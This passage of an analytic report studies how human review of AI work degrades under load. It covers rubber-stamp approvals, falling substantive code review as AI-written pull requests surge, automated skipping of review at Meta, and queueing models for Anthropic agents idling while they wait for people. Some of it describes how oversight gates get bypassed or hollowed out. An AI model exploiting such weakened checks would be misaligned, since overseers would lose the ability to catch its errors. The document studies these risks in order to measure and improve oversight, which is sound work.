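In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect approval fatigue with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They cite research that mental overload makes people rely more on such shortcuts. They argue more broadly that supervising AI agents wears down the skills that supervision needs, because someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at the task and so becomes worse at spotting mistakes in it.

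Mitchell and colleagues also describe a loop that could make this worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's quick "yes" counts as a success. The training then favours confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage even quicker approvals. At a gate, the average review time would fall and the queue would shorten while the reviews lost their value. They present this loop as a risk in a position paper, without data from a working system.

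### Telling faster review from shallower review

A shorter review can be as good as a longer one. In the patent study, examiners granted more patents immediately after a promotion, but their grant rate then drifted down. After nine years at GS-14, it was about seven percentage points lower than in their first year at that grade, and obviousness rejections had become more common. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learned to find good grounds for refusal in the time they had. They also accept that experienced examiners can work faster, and question only whether the office cuts their time per application by too much.

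Better tools can also help, such as an automatic check of the order number, which could save the refund clerk a minute without hiding any errors. Mitchell and colleagues agree that such checks are useful, as is grouping related actions into a single review, but they doubt that tools or practice will be enough. They argue that people learned to judge search results, but an agent asks them to authorise a chain of actions as it unfolds, and agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This may well be true at some gates and not others, so it is worth measuring.

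Rejection and edit rates are the easiest figures to collect. In the example of the hurried clerk, the share of claims rejected would drop from 4.0% to 3.1%, but a better agent would have the same effect. Planting known errors among the claims and having a second person thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved ones can show whether the drop came from rushed review or a better agent.

| What has changed | Claims rejected | Errors among approved claims | Planted errors caught |
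|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (5-minute reviews) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| The clerk has learned to do the same review in 3 minutes | 4.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| The agent makes fewer errors | 3.1% | 0.8% | 80% |
| The clerk checks less | 3.1% | 2.0% | 62% |

If the clerk can correct a refund instead of refusing it, the edit rate can be interpreted the same way as the rejection rate. A drop in edits is a good sign only if rechecks find no more errors than before. It also helps to record which kinds of correction disappear. At the patent office, the most time-consuming rejections declined most consistently. If the clerk still corrects obvious typing mistakes but no longer finds errors that require a call to the warehouse, the reviews have probably become shallower.

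The shop would need to plant about 100 errors in each period to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 62% with reasonable confidence. At five a day, that takes 20 working days. The planted errors would also add 4% to the clerk's claims and lengthen the average wait from 12 minutes to about 15. The shop has to make sure that no planted refund is ever paid, and the errors have to resemble real ones, or the clerk will learn to recognise the test.

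Planting errors at random times would also help the shop distinguish inexperience from a reaction to load, because learning should last from one day to the next, while a reaction to load comes and goes with the queue. If the clerk catches 80% of the planted errors in quiet hours but 60% in busy ones, inexperience can't be the reason. Comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift would reveal fatigue.

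Mitchell and colleagues suggest some measures that need no planted errors, such as whether reviewers spend longer on complicated requests than on simple ones and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that a bank that claims a person approves an agent's important actions should fail the test if its logs show reviewers accepting actions reflexively.

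All of these measures are workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers may adapt to whatever their manager counts. A clerk who knows that very short reviews look suspicious can leave a claim open on the screen for five minutes without reading it, which would slow the queue as much as checking it would.

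## A software company that doubled its code output: where the review delay went

Besides hurrying, another response to a full gate is *bypass*, letting items through without a substantive human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured both delay and bypass at a company whose developers had begun to write most of their code with AI.

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. They could use the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code without a spending limit. Output per active developer rose from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. In July 2026 the chief technology officer and colleagues published a study, later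 revised, based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

### Timing a pull request

A *pull request* is a developer's proposal to add new code to a shared program. The developer writes the code, saves it in steps called commits, and opens the request. Colleagues read the code and comment on it, ask for changes, or approve it. Merging the request adds the code to the program. A pull request is therefore a review gate, although the reviewers here are developers who also submit their own code for review.

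He and colleagues divide the life of a pull request into three stages:

- *Coding lead* runs from the first commit until the developer opens the request.
- *Pickup* runs from the opening until another person first reviews or comments on the request.
- *Review lead* runs from that moment until somebody merges or closes the request.

The three together make up the *cycle time*. Pickup is the closest match to the wait (W). Review lead is harder to interpret because it includes reading, the author's revisions and any wait for the reviewer to return to the request. None of the stages measures reading time alone.

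Pickup ends only when a person responds, because counting automated reviews would make the wait look negligible. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a median time to the first AI review of one to five minutes.

### Twice the load per reviewer

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of requests per reviewer about doubled. The median request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

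Hiring didn't help much, because each new developer writes code as well as reviewing it. Total volume grew 3.1-fold and output per active developer 2.1-fold, which implies that the number of active developers grew about 1.5-fold. The number of reviewers grew with the number of developers, but not enough to match the increase in what each developer produced. By contrast, an insurer that hires another clerk to review repair quotes adds no quotes to the queue.

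The study didn't measure utilisation directly, so it can't show how close the reviewers were to capacity. If review times and the share of requests that needed review had stayed the same, doubling the load would have overwhelmed any team that was already using more than half of its reviewing time. But reviewing time isn't fixed at such a company, because developers divide their day between writing and reviewing, and the target counted only merged code, not reviews.

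The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, so reviewing can hardly have filled their working time. Reviews may have been delayed because developers were willing to set aside only limited time for them. The shortage may also have been concentrated among a few people, since He and colleagues found that a small number of reviewers handled far more requests than the rest. For example, a change to an old payment system may need review by the one colleague who understands it, and that colleague's queue can be full while others have time to spare.

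### Delay rose, then fell

To track delay, He and colleagues used the 90th percentile of cycle time among merged pull requests, which only the slowest tenth exceed. This figure rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026, even though developers were producing more than ever.

The overall figure fell because a smaller share of pull requests received a *substantive* review, meaning one with at least one comment written by a person, and not because reviewing got faster. For pull requests that did receive one, the 90th percentile was about 63 hours before the rise, peaked near 114 hours, and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

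An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of requests that get a substantive review take more than 60 hours, compared with 4% of the others. If 40% of requests get a substantive review, 10.4% of all requests take more than 60 hours (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4%), so the 90th percentile is just above 60 hours. If the share that gets a substantive review falls to 20%, only 7.2% of all requests take more than 60 hours, and the 90th percentile falls below 60 hours even though neither group has become faster.

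The next table gives the shares that He and colleagues report and combines them with the 3.1-fold growth in volume and the 1.5-fold growth in reviewers:

| | Share before the rise | Share at the end | Growth in number | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Substantive human review | 39% | 21% | 1.7× | 1.1× |
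| Approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 13.7× | – |

The number of substantively reviewed requests grew by 3.1 × 21/39, or about 1.7-fold. Dividing by the growth in reviewers gives 1.1, so each reviewer did only about a tenth more of this work, while approvals without comment doubled. This estimate is rough because the shares and the volume may not start from the same months. Substantive review had peaked at about 48% of merged requests before the target, and measured from that peak, the number per reviewer would have fallen by about a tenth. The direct count also shows little change, with the median reviewer's commented reviews staying at about three a month.

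Utilisation rises in proportion to the share of substantive reviews, so cutting that share from 39% to 21% offset nearly all of the extra load. If the company had kept it at 39%, each reviewer would have had twice as many substantive reviews to do.

By the end of the study, 79% of pull requests passed without a substantive human review, compared with 61% before. Reviewers probably read some of these carefully. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may approve a change without comment, and the records look the same as if they had approved it without reading. But late in the study, the company also began approving some requests automatically, without anyone reading them at the gate.

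Longer requests could partly explain why the substantive queue stayed slow when the number of such reviews per reviewer barely grew. If the requests under substantive review grew as much as the median one, each reviewer had nearly twice as many lines to read. Developers may also have approved the easy requests without proper review and kept the difficult ones for substantive review, in which case the typical substantive review would take longer even with no queue. The rise from 63 to 73 hours is therefore not a clean measure of congestion.

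The cycle times also include the time spent writing the code. A request that took 114 hours may have spent two days on its author's computer before anyone could review it. The figures cover only merged requests, so they leave out any still open when the study ended. Little's law can't be used to estimate the backlog from them because it requires the average time, and these are 90th percentiles.

### Extra delay for AI-written code

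The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI. These made up almost none of the total at the start of the study and about 90% at the end. He and colleagues compared them with other requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target, the differences were:

| Stage | AI-written requests compared with others |
|---|---|
| Coding lead | 3% shorter |
| Pickup | 15% longer |
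| Review lead | 20% longer |
| Total cycle time | 22% longer |

Each percentage comes from a separate estimate on a logarithmic scale, so the stages don't add up exactly to the total.

AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the requests, not that authors had more to fix. They attribute the delay to AI speeding up writing while reviewers' capacity stays the same.

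But the comparison is weak evidence for the bottleneck. A crowded queue should delay all requests that need the same reviewers, whether or not AI wrote them, and comparing requests within the same month removes any delay they share. The 20% therefore measures how much longer AI-written requests took than others under similar conditions. Developers also chose when to use AI, so they may have used it on tasks that were harder to review for reasons other than size. By the last months, few requests without the label remained for comparison.

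In public software projects, AI-written code is often merged faster than code written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from every agent it examined merged sooner, on average, than those from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also reports that agents' requests had a shorter median time to merge in every month it covers, and that people review fewer of them. In projects that merge some requests without review, agents' requests skipped review 69% of the time for tests and 25% of the time for bug fixes.

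These results can be consistent with the company's slower reviews. Its 20% figure covers only the time after a person starts reviewing, so it excludes requests that nobody reviews. Agents' code can merge sooner on average because much of it skips the queue, even if the code that people review takes longer.

### Quality after the bypass

He et al. checked the quality of the company's code in several ways and found no sudden decline, even though hurried reviewers miss more problems.

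The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%. This share is a weak measure of quality, because a lenient review can let bad code through. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, are more informative. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

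He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of an AI-written request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature. Authors seem to have been generally busier after using AI, without spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

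This check could miss many repairs because it covers two weeks at most and counts only those by the original author. It also doesn't show whether a fix concerns the same files. None of the measures covers service failures, or code that works today but is hard to change later. The number of bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than total output. Without the company's list of reported bugs, He and colleagues can't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

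Code can also pass every such check without anyone at the company understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that human review comments per line of code have fallen in leading open-source AI projects. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If those people can't, work on it stops until they can. Auditing a sample takes less time than reviewing every change. However, each failure would hold up everything that depends on the audited work.

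### Longer waits in open-source projects

The company is a single and unusual case, with unlimited AI tools and a public target. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, offer a useful comparison from open-source software, where outsiders can propose changes to a project and its regular contributors review them. They studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 people over seven months in 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with the later ones:

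| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Reviews that approved the request | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |

Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The requests had not become shorter, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that requests waited longer in the queue while reviewers examined them less.

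That fits the pattern at the company, but the delay may have grown simply because agents began submitting more of their work in the evening. Like the refund claims that arrived overnight, a request that an agent opens at 19:30 may wait until 9:00 the next morning, or 13 and a half hours. A shift to evening submissions could have raised the median this much with no change in the reviewers' load, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Better code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments, but they have no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

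### Choosing what may skip review

At the company, individual reviewers decided which changes to approve without comment. Meta has instead written rules for which changes may skip human review. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which they built with other Meta engineers. Within a year, changes per developer had risen by 51% and code per change by 106%, so each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

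Meta's system first excludes certain sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a failure. Normally, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, but the limit for trusted automated sources can be as high as 50%. Finally, a language model must classify every part of the change, with high confidence, as one of a list of safe types, such as deleting code that no longer does anything. Changes that fail any step go to a person.

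The system had put more than 331,000 changes into use by the time of the paper. Developers reverted these changes at a third of the usual rate, and the changes caused serious incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate. Their median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes people reviewed. These comparisons are biased in the system's favour, because it picks the safest changes and leaves the rest to people. The comparisons also don't show what human reviewers would have caught in the same changes.

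As with the one-minute refund claims, reviewing only the riskier changes probably saves less time than the number of skipped changes suggests, because the safest changes tend to be the quickest to review.

### Whether AI reviewers shorten the queue

Automated review could also help people review faster instead of replacing them, but it may bring them more work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who used it with 1,902 who didn't.

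Maintainers who adopted the AI reviewer then handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. To keep utilisation the same, they would have to spend about 9% less time on each request. Requests from people merged slightly faster with an AI review, but those from automated accounts merged more slowly. The number of automated requests also kept growing after the initial surge in human requests had faded. Maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, so some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

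*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* also suggests that faster reviews don't necessarily lighten the load. In its survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, 68% of those asked said that AI had made their reviews faster. Yet 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume than before colleagues used AI to write code, and only 22% found it easier. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to try it. One of the changes that developers rated most helpful was moving work back to the author, for example by having authors deal with an AI reviewer's comments before asking a colleague to look.

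## Agents at Anthropic that wait for people: when a full gate stops the senders

At the software company, new pull requests kept arriving no matter how many were already waiting for review. Many of Anthropic's own agents instead stop working when they need a person's input. In an *interactive session*, an employee gives a task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which works until it needs an instruction, a decision or an approval, and then does nothing until the employee replies.

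Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention the bottleneck for the agents' output in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Their study, published by Anthropic on 16 October, found that by August interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the research organisations, and that the study draws on usage data, employment records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

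The figure most relevant to queueing is that agents were idle about 80% of the time, but press accounts describe it differently. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives it as the share of session time agents spend waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, also calls it a share of elapsed time, but the summary attached to the article calls it a share of session *delays*. A share of delays could mean much less waiting. If an hour-long session had ten minutes of delays, eight of them spent waiting for the employee, people would account for 80% of the delays, but the agent would still have worked for 50 of the 60 minutes.

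The first wording is probably right. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, Hochstein (2026) writes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

Even then, the share of time agents are idle depends on how long a session counts as open. Suppose ten sessions each last an hour, including 12 minutes of waiting, and two of them then stay open overnight for another 16 hours each. The agents are idle for 34 of 42 hours, or 81%. If the count stopped half an hour after the employee left, they would be idle 27% of the time.

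The six-to-one ratio is similarly ambiguous, because "agent hours" may or may not include idle time. A session that stays open day and night lasts 168 hours a week, about four times a 40-hour working week. If idle time counts, an employee with one or two such sessions would reach six to one. If it doesn't, and agents are idle 80% of the time, the employee would need about seven sessions.

### A backlog that cannot keep growing

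The earlier formulas assume that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue is, which is wrong for agents that stop.

Suppose an employee runs six agents and leaves for an hour-long meeting. Each agent does what it can and then stops to wait for an answer. The employee returns to at most six questions and, at two minutes each, can answer them all within about 12 minutes. If the agents had kept working and together sent 24 questions an hour, 24 would be waiting. The employee can answer 30 an hour, but new questions would still arrive at 24 an hour, so catching up would take four hours.

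The agents that stopped spared the employee this backlog, but they lost most of an hour's work. Similarly, an agent that stops at night leaves one question for the morning, rather than the 53 claims the refund shop's agent left, but makes no progress overnight. Congestion therefore appears as idle agents, and a manager who looked only at the length of the list could easily miss it.

Queueing theorists call this a *finite-source queue*, or the machine-repair model, after a mechanic who looks after a group of machines. A stopped agent cannot ask a second question until a reviewer answers the first, just as a broken machine cannot break down again until the mechanic fixes it.

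### How many agents one person can serve

Let t be the time an agent works between questions and s the time the employee takes to read a question and answer it. With t = 10 minutes and s = 2 minutes, one agent goes through a 12-minute cycle and needs the employee for two minutes of it. If every cycle is perfectly regular, the employee can serve six agents in turn without making any of them queue. In general, one person saturates at:

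(t + s)/s = 1 + t/s agents

Beyond that number, the employee sets the pace. With n agents, going round all of them once takes n × s minutes, in which each agent works for only t minutes. The share of time each one is idle, including the time the employee spends on its answer, is:

1 − t/(n × s)

With 25 agents, a round takes 50 minutes. Each agent works for 10 minutes and is idle for 40, or 80% of the time. On average, five agents are at work (t/s). The employee still gives 30 answers an hour, the same as with six agents, so the 19 additional agents add idle time but no output.

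Real questions come at irregular times, so some agents queue even when the employee has time to spare. If answer times are exponential, the average delay can be worked out by adding one agent at a time. An agent that stops finds, on average, as many others ahead of it as there would be if it did not belong to the group. The average time from question to answer is then:

time to answer with n agents = s × (1 + idle agents in a group of n − 1)

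Little's law converts this into the average number of idle agents for the next step:

idle agents in a group of n = n × time to answer/(t + time to answer)

A single agent gets its answer in two minutes and is idle for 2/12 of the time, so the average number of idle agents is 0.17. A second agent raises the time to answer to 2 × 1.17, or 2.33 minutes, and the average number idle to 0.38. Repeating the two steps gives:

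| Agents | Employee busy | Answers per hour | Time from question to answer | Each agent idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5.0 | 2 min | 17% |
| 3 | 47% | 14.1 | 2.8 min | 22% |
| 6 | 81% | 24.2 | 4.8 min | 33% |
| 10 | 98% | 29.4 | 10.4 min | 51% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 30.0 | 20 min | 67% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 30.0 | 40 min | 80% |

At the saturation point of six agents, the employee gives about four fifths of the maximum number of answers. Four more agents raise output by 21%, and the next 15 raise it by less than 2%.

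The ordinary one-reviewer formula would overstate these delays. For an employee who is busy 98% of the time, it gives almost two hours from question to answer, compared with about ten minutes here.

Adding agents can even reduce output if it slows each answer. After 40 minutes on other things, the employee may need time to recall what an agent was doing. If that raised the time per answer from two minutes to three, 25 agents would get only 20 answers an hour, fewer than six agents get at two minutes each.

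Sharing the questions among colleagues would help, as it does for the insurer's clerks. If five employees answered one shared list for 30 agents, the average time to answer would fall from 4.8 minutes to 3.2. This works only if the employees understand one another's tasks, which is less likely for a research experiment than for a repair quote.

### Other explanations for 80%

The example with 25 agents matches the figure reported at Anthropic, but so do cases where nobody is overloaded. An employee might give an agent a task at 13:00 and go home at 17:00, just as the agent stops to ask a question. If the reply comes at 9:00 the next morning, the agent has worked for four hours and been idle for 16.

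Another possibility is that the agents stop very often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the median stretch of work between human turns was about 45 seconds in Claude Code usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. An agent that worked for 45 seconds at a time and waited three minutes for each reply would also be idle 80% of the time.

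| Situation | Work between questions | Time to answer | Employee busy answering | Effect of another agent on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 agents, one employee | 10 min | 40 min | almost 100% | almost none |
| One agent, left overnight | 4 hours | 16 hours | close to 0% | could double it |
| One agent with short runs | 45 sec | 3 min | up to 80% | at least a modest gain |

In the last row, the employee is busy 80% of the time only if reading and replying take the full three minutes. Someone who replies in 20 seconds and spends the rest of the three minutes on e-mail has plenty of time for a second agent.

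The idle share therefore cannot show whether Anthropic's employees are saturated. A company would also need to know what the employee was doing while each agent waited. The clearest sign of saturation is that the employee was answering other agents. The company should count waits during nights and meetings separately, because a second agent could still be useful then. A simpler test is to have an employee run two more agents for a week. If the employee finishes no more work, attention is probably the limit.

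The interviews suggest that some employees are overloaded. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". But a few interviews cannot show how much of the 80% comes from overloaded employees.

### Longer runs, longer answers

Since one person saturates at 1 + t/s agents, longer runs should allow each person to supervise more of them. The Decoder reports that in the February data, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median barely changed. The formula uses the average run length, which these figures do not give. The average is probably above the median because a few runs are so long.

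If runs averaged 45 seconds and answers took two minutes, one person would reach capacity at about 1.4 agents. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* is consistent with this low number. Even developers who had at some point run several agents at once spent more than 80% of their active time on a single one. The heaviest users ran four or more only 3.9% of the time. The research also describes people who prompt one agent, wait, and then switch to another, so extra terminals add little. Jellyfish sells software that tracks engineering teams, and its customers may not be typical.

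Experienced users also let the agent act without asking more often. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Runs last longer because the agent doesn't stop to ask, but users lose the chance to refuse an action. Experienced users did interrupt a running agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

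But a longer run may leave more to read. If the run and the person's answer both take twice as long, the person can still serve only six agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, suggests that the amount to read can grow faster than the work. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output in sessions with novices, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in sessions with experts. At 250 words a minute, reading all the output from one prompt would take the novice 2.4 minutes and the expert almost 13.

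If an agent's working time is proportional to the number of actions it takes, an expert's agent works 2.4 times as long as a novice's but produces more than five times as much to read. An expert who read every word could then serve fewer agents than a novice, though experts probably know which parts they can skip.

Hardly anyone at Anthropic can be reading everything. Hochstein takes these figures from a chart in the workforce study, which assumes the same reading speed:

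| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent 40 hours a week reading could get through at most about 9% of the agents' output in full, and one with ten hours a week could get through a little over 2%. Probably not all of the output needs review, though, because much of what a programming agent writes is likely to be commands and intermediate notes, and a person can often judge the result from a short summary or a test.

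Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents and by using agents to supervise other agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this *meta-work*. Business Today reports that its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One example Hochstein highlights is an agent that sorts other agents' requests before they reach a person.

How much such an agent helps depends on which questions it takes over. Suppose half the questions need 30 seconds and the other half need three and a half minutes, so the average is still two minutes. If the sorting agent answered all the quick ones immediately, each agent would question the employee every 20 minutes of work instead of every ten. But the remaining answers would take three and a half minutes each, so the saturation point would rise only from six agents to 6.7. Removing half the questions at random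 would raise it to 11.

A sorting agent could also show the employee what is urgent. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger. Hochstein connects this with an older problem in automation design: machines lack a good model of what the people around them are doing, so they cannot tell when to interrupt.

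### Whether an idle agent matters

Hochstein also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The comparison with factory machines can mislead because a broken loom ties up money and floor space, while a stopped agent uses little computing power and an employee can open another session at almost no cost. It may make sense to run more agents than the saturation formula suggests, so that a question is always ready when the employee has a free moment.

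Anthropic has become more productive by several measures despite the idle time. Code commits per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express. More code is not necessarily more useful work, and People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports that Anthropic warned against treating such gains as proof of better business performance.

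An outside assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also gives some reason to doubt that waiting agents have held back Anthropic's main work. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the models' capabilities.

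Agents may still have waited a long time for answers. METR was not measuring idle time, and scores could have risen faster still if people had replied sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

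Idle time does matter when it holds up work that someone needs. Suppose an employee has 24 tasks for agents, each with four stretches of ten minutes' work. A two-minute answer follows each stretch, and the last answer approves the result. Four turns is about the typical length of a session in the June data from Anthropic. The employee could start all 24 agents at once, or run six at a time and start a new one whenever a task is finished:

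| | 24 agents at once | Six at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until a task is finished | 179 min | 125 min |
| Time until the first task is finished | 156 min | 48 min |
| Time until the last task is finished | 202 min | 202 min |

Both methods keep the employee equally busy. With 24 agents, the employee answers every agent's first question before any agent's second, so all the tasks advance slowly together and none is finished for more than two and a half hours. With six agents, the first results are ready in under an hour. The times for six agents include how long tasks wait before the employee starts them, so the saving does not come from leaving out that wait.

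Six at a time is clearly better if 24 customers are each waiting for one of the results. But if all 24 tasks belong to one software release that cannot go out until the last task is done, the customers get it after 202 minutes either way, and the extra idle time does not affect them.

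## Content moderation: choosing what enters the queue and in what order

An employee can limit what reaches the queue by starting only six agents at a time, but a social network can't ask its users to stop posting, so it has to choose which posts its reviewers see. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is about 4 million posts a month per reviewer, or about a seventh of a second per post for someone working 160 hours a month.

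*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, the later version of a paper by Lykouris and Weng, models a platform that makes three decisions. When a post arrives, the platform uses a classifier to decide whether the post stays up for now and whether a person should check it. When a reviewer becomes free, the platform decides which waiting post to review next.

A refund waits for approval, but a classifier's decision on a post takes effect immediately and stands until a reviewer corrects it. The harm from waiting therefore comes from wrong decisions, which let a harmful post collect views or keep a harmless one hidden. Each post also has a lifetime, after which people no longer look at it and a review is useless.

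### When reviewers can check half of the posts

The paper tests two simple policies on an example in which one post arrives each period and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in any period. Suppose a period is one minute, so a review takes two minutes on average, and each post has a lifetime of 100 minutes. The classifier cannot distinguish between the posts, and its decision on an unchecked post causes an average of one unit of harm a minute, or 100 over the post's lifetime.

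If the platform sends nothing to the reviewer, the average loss is 100 per post. If it sends everything, the backlog grows by one post every two minutes. After an hour, 30 posts are waiting, and a new one waits an hour for review. After 100 minutes, the wait is as long as a post's lifetime. From then on the reviewer is always busy, but every decision comes too late to prevent harm, and the average loss rises back towards 100. Lykouris and Weng prove a weaker result, that the loss is at least two thirds of the maximum once the system has run for 21 lifetimes.

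At best, the reviewer can check half of the posts on arrival, for an average loss of 50. A fixed threshold can't get close to this because the classifier gives every post the same score, so the threshold sends either all of them or none for review.

Sending every post to review fails partly because the reviewer starts with the oldest. Starting with the newest would cut the average loss to about 51, since half the posts would be reviewed almost at once and the rest never. That amounts to letting half the posts through at random, which is fine when they are all alike but wastes reviews when some need a check more than others.

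### How BACID decides

The algorithm that Lykouris and Weng propose is BACID, short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay. *Idiosyncrasy* is the part of a post's harm that the classifier can't predict from its type, such as "text" or "video". BACID goes through these steps:

1. It leaves a new post up if posts of that type do no harm on average, and otherwise removes it.
2. It calculates the value of a human check, which is the expected loss per minute from that first decision (r) times the post's lifetime (ℓ).
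3. It multiplies this value by a constant, β, and sends the post to review if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
4. When choosing what to review next, it multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. The type with the highest result comes first, starting with its oldest post.

The paper sets β to 1/√(number of types × longest lifetime). In the example this is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10. The platform sends a post to review whenever ten or fewer are waiting. The backlog soon settles at 10 or 11 posts. Half of all posts enter it and wait an average of 22 minutes for a decision. The average loss is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 22, or 61.

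| Policy | Average loss per post |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | 100 |
| Check everything, oldest first | close to 100 |
| BACID | 61 |
| Check half, with no wait | 50 |

A backlog of ten is longer than necessary in this example. Sending a post only when no other post is waiting would reduce the loss to 51, because a new post arrives every minute and the reviewer never runs out of work. On a real platform, posts arrive irregularly, so a short backlog keeps reviewers busy during lulls.

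By Little's law, BACID can use the backlog to measure the loss from delay, since each post on the list adds to that loss for as long as it waits. The backlog plays much the same role as the cost of a reviewer's hour in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. It rises when reviewers fall behind and falls when they catch up, so the platform doesn't need to forecast posts or staffing.

The most doubtful posts are also not always the most valuable to review. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically send a post to people if its expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Suppose half of the posts of one type do 0.2 units of harm a minute and the other half do 0.2 units of good. For these posts r is only 0.1, because a wrong decision has little effect, even though their average of exactly zero makes them look like ideal cases for review. Now suppose 90% of the posts of another type do one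 unit of good a minute and 10% do five units of harm. The average post is clearly beneficial, so these posts stay up, but r is 0.5 because one in ten does serious damage.

If both types have a lifetime of 100 minutes, β is about 0.07. BACID would then send a post of the first type to review only if no other post of that type was waiting, and a post of the second type only if no more than three others of its type were waiting.

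### What the guarantee covers

Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's excess average loss over an idealised benchmark grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime. If posts stayed in view for 100 times as long, this limit would be ten times as high, while the excess loss from checking everything or nothing could be 100 times as high. They also show that in some settings, no fixed rule without randomness can make the excess grow more slowly than the square root.

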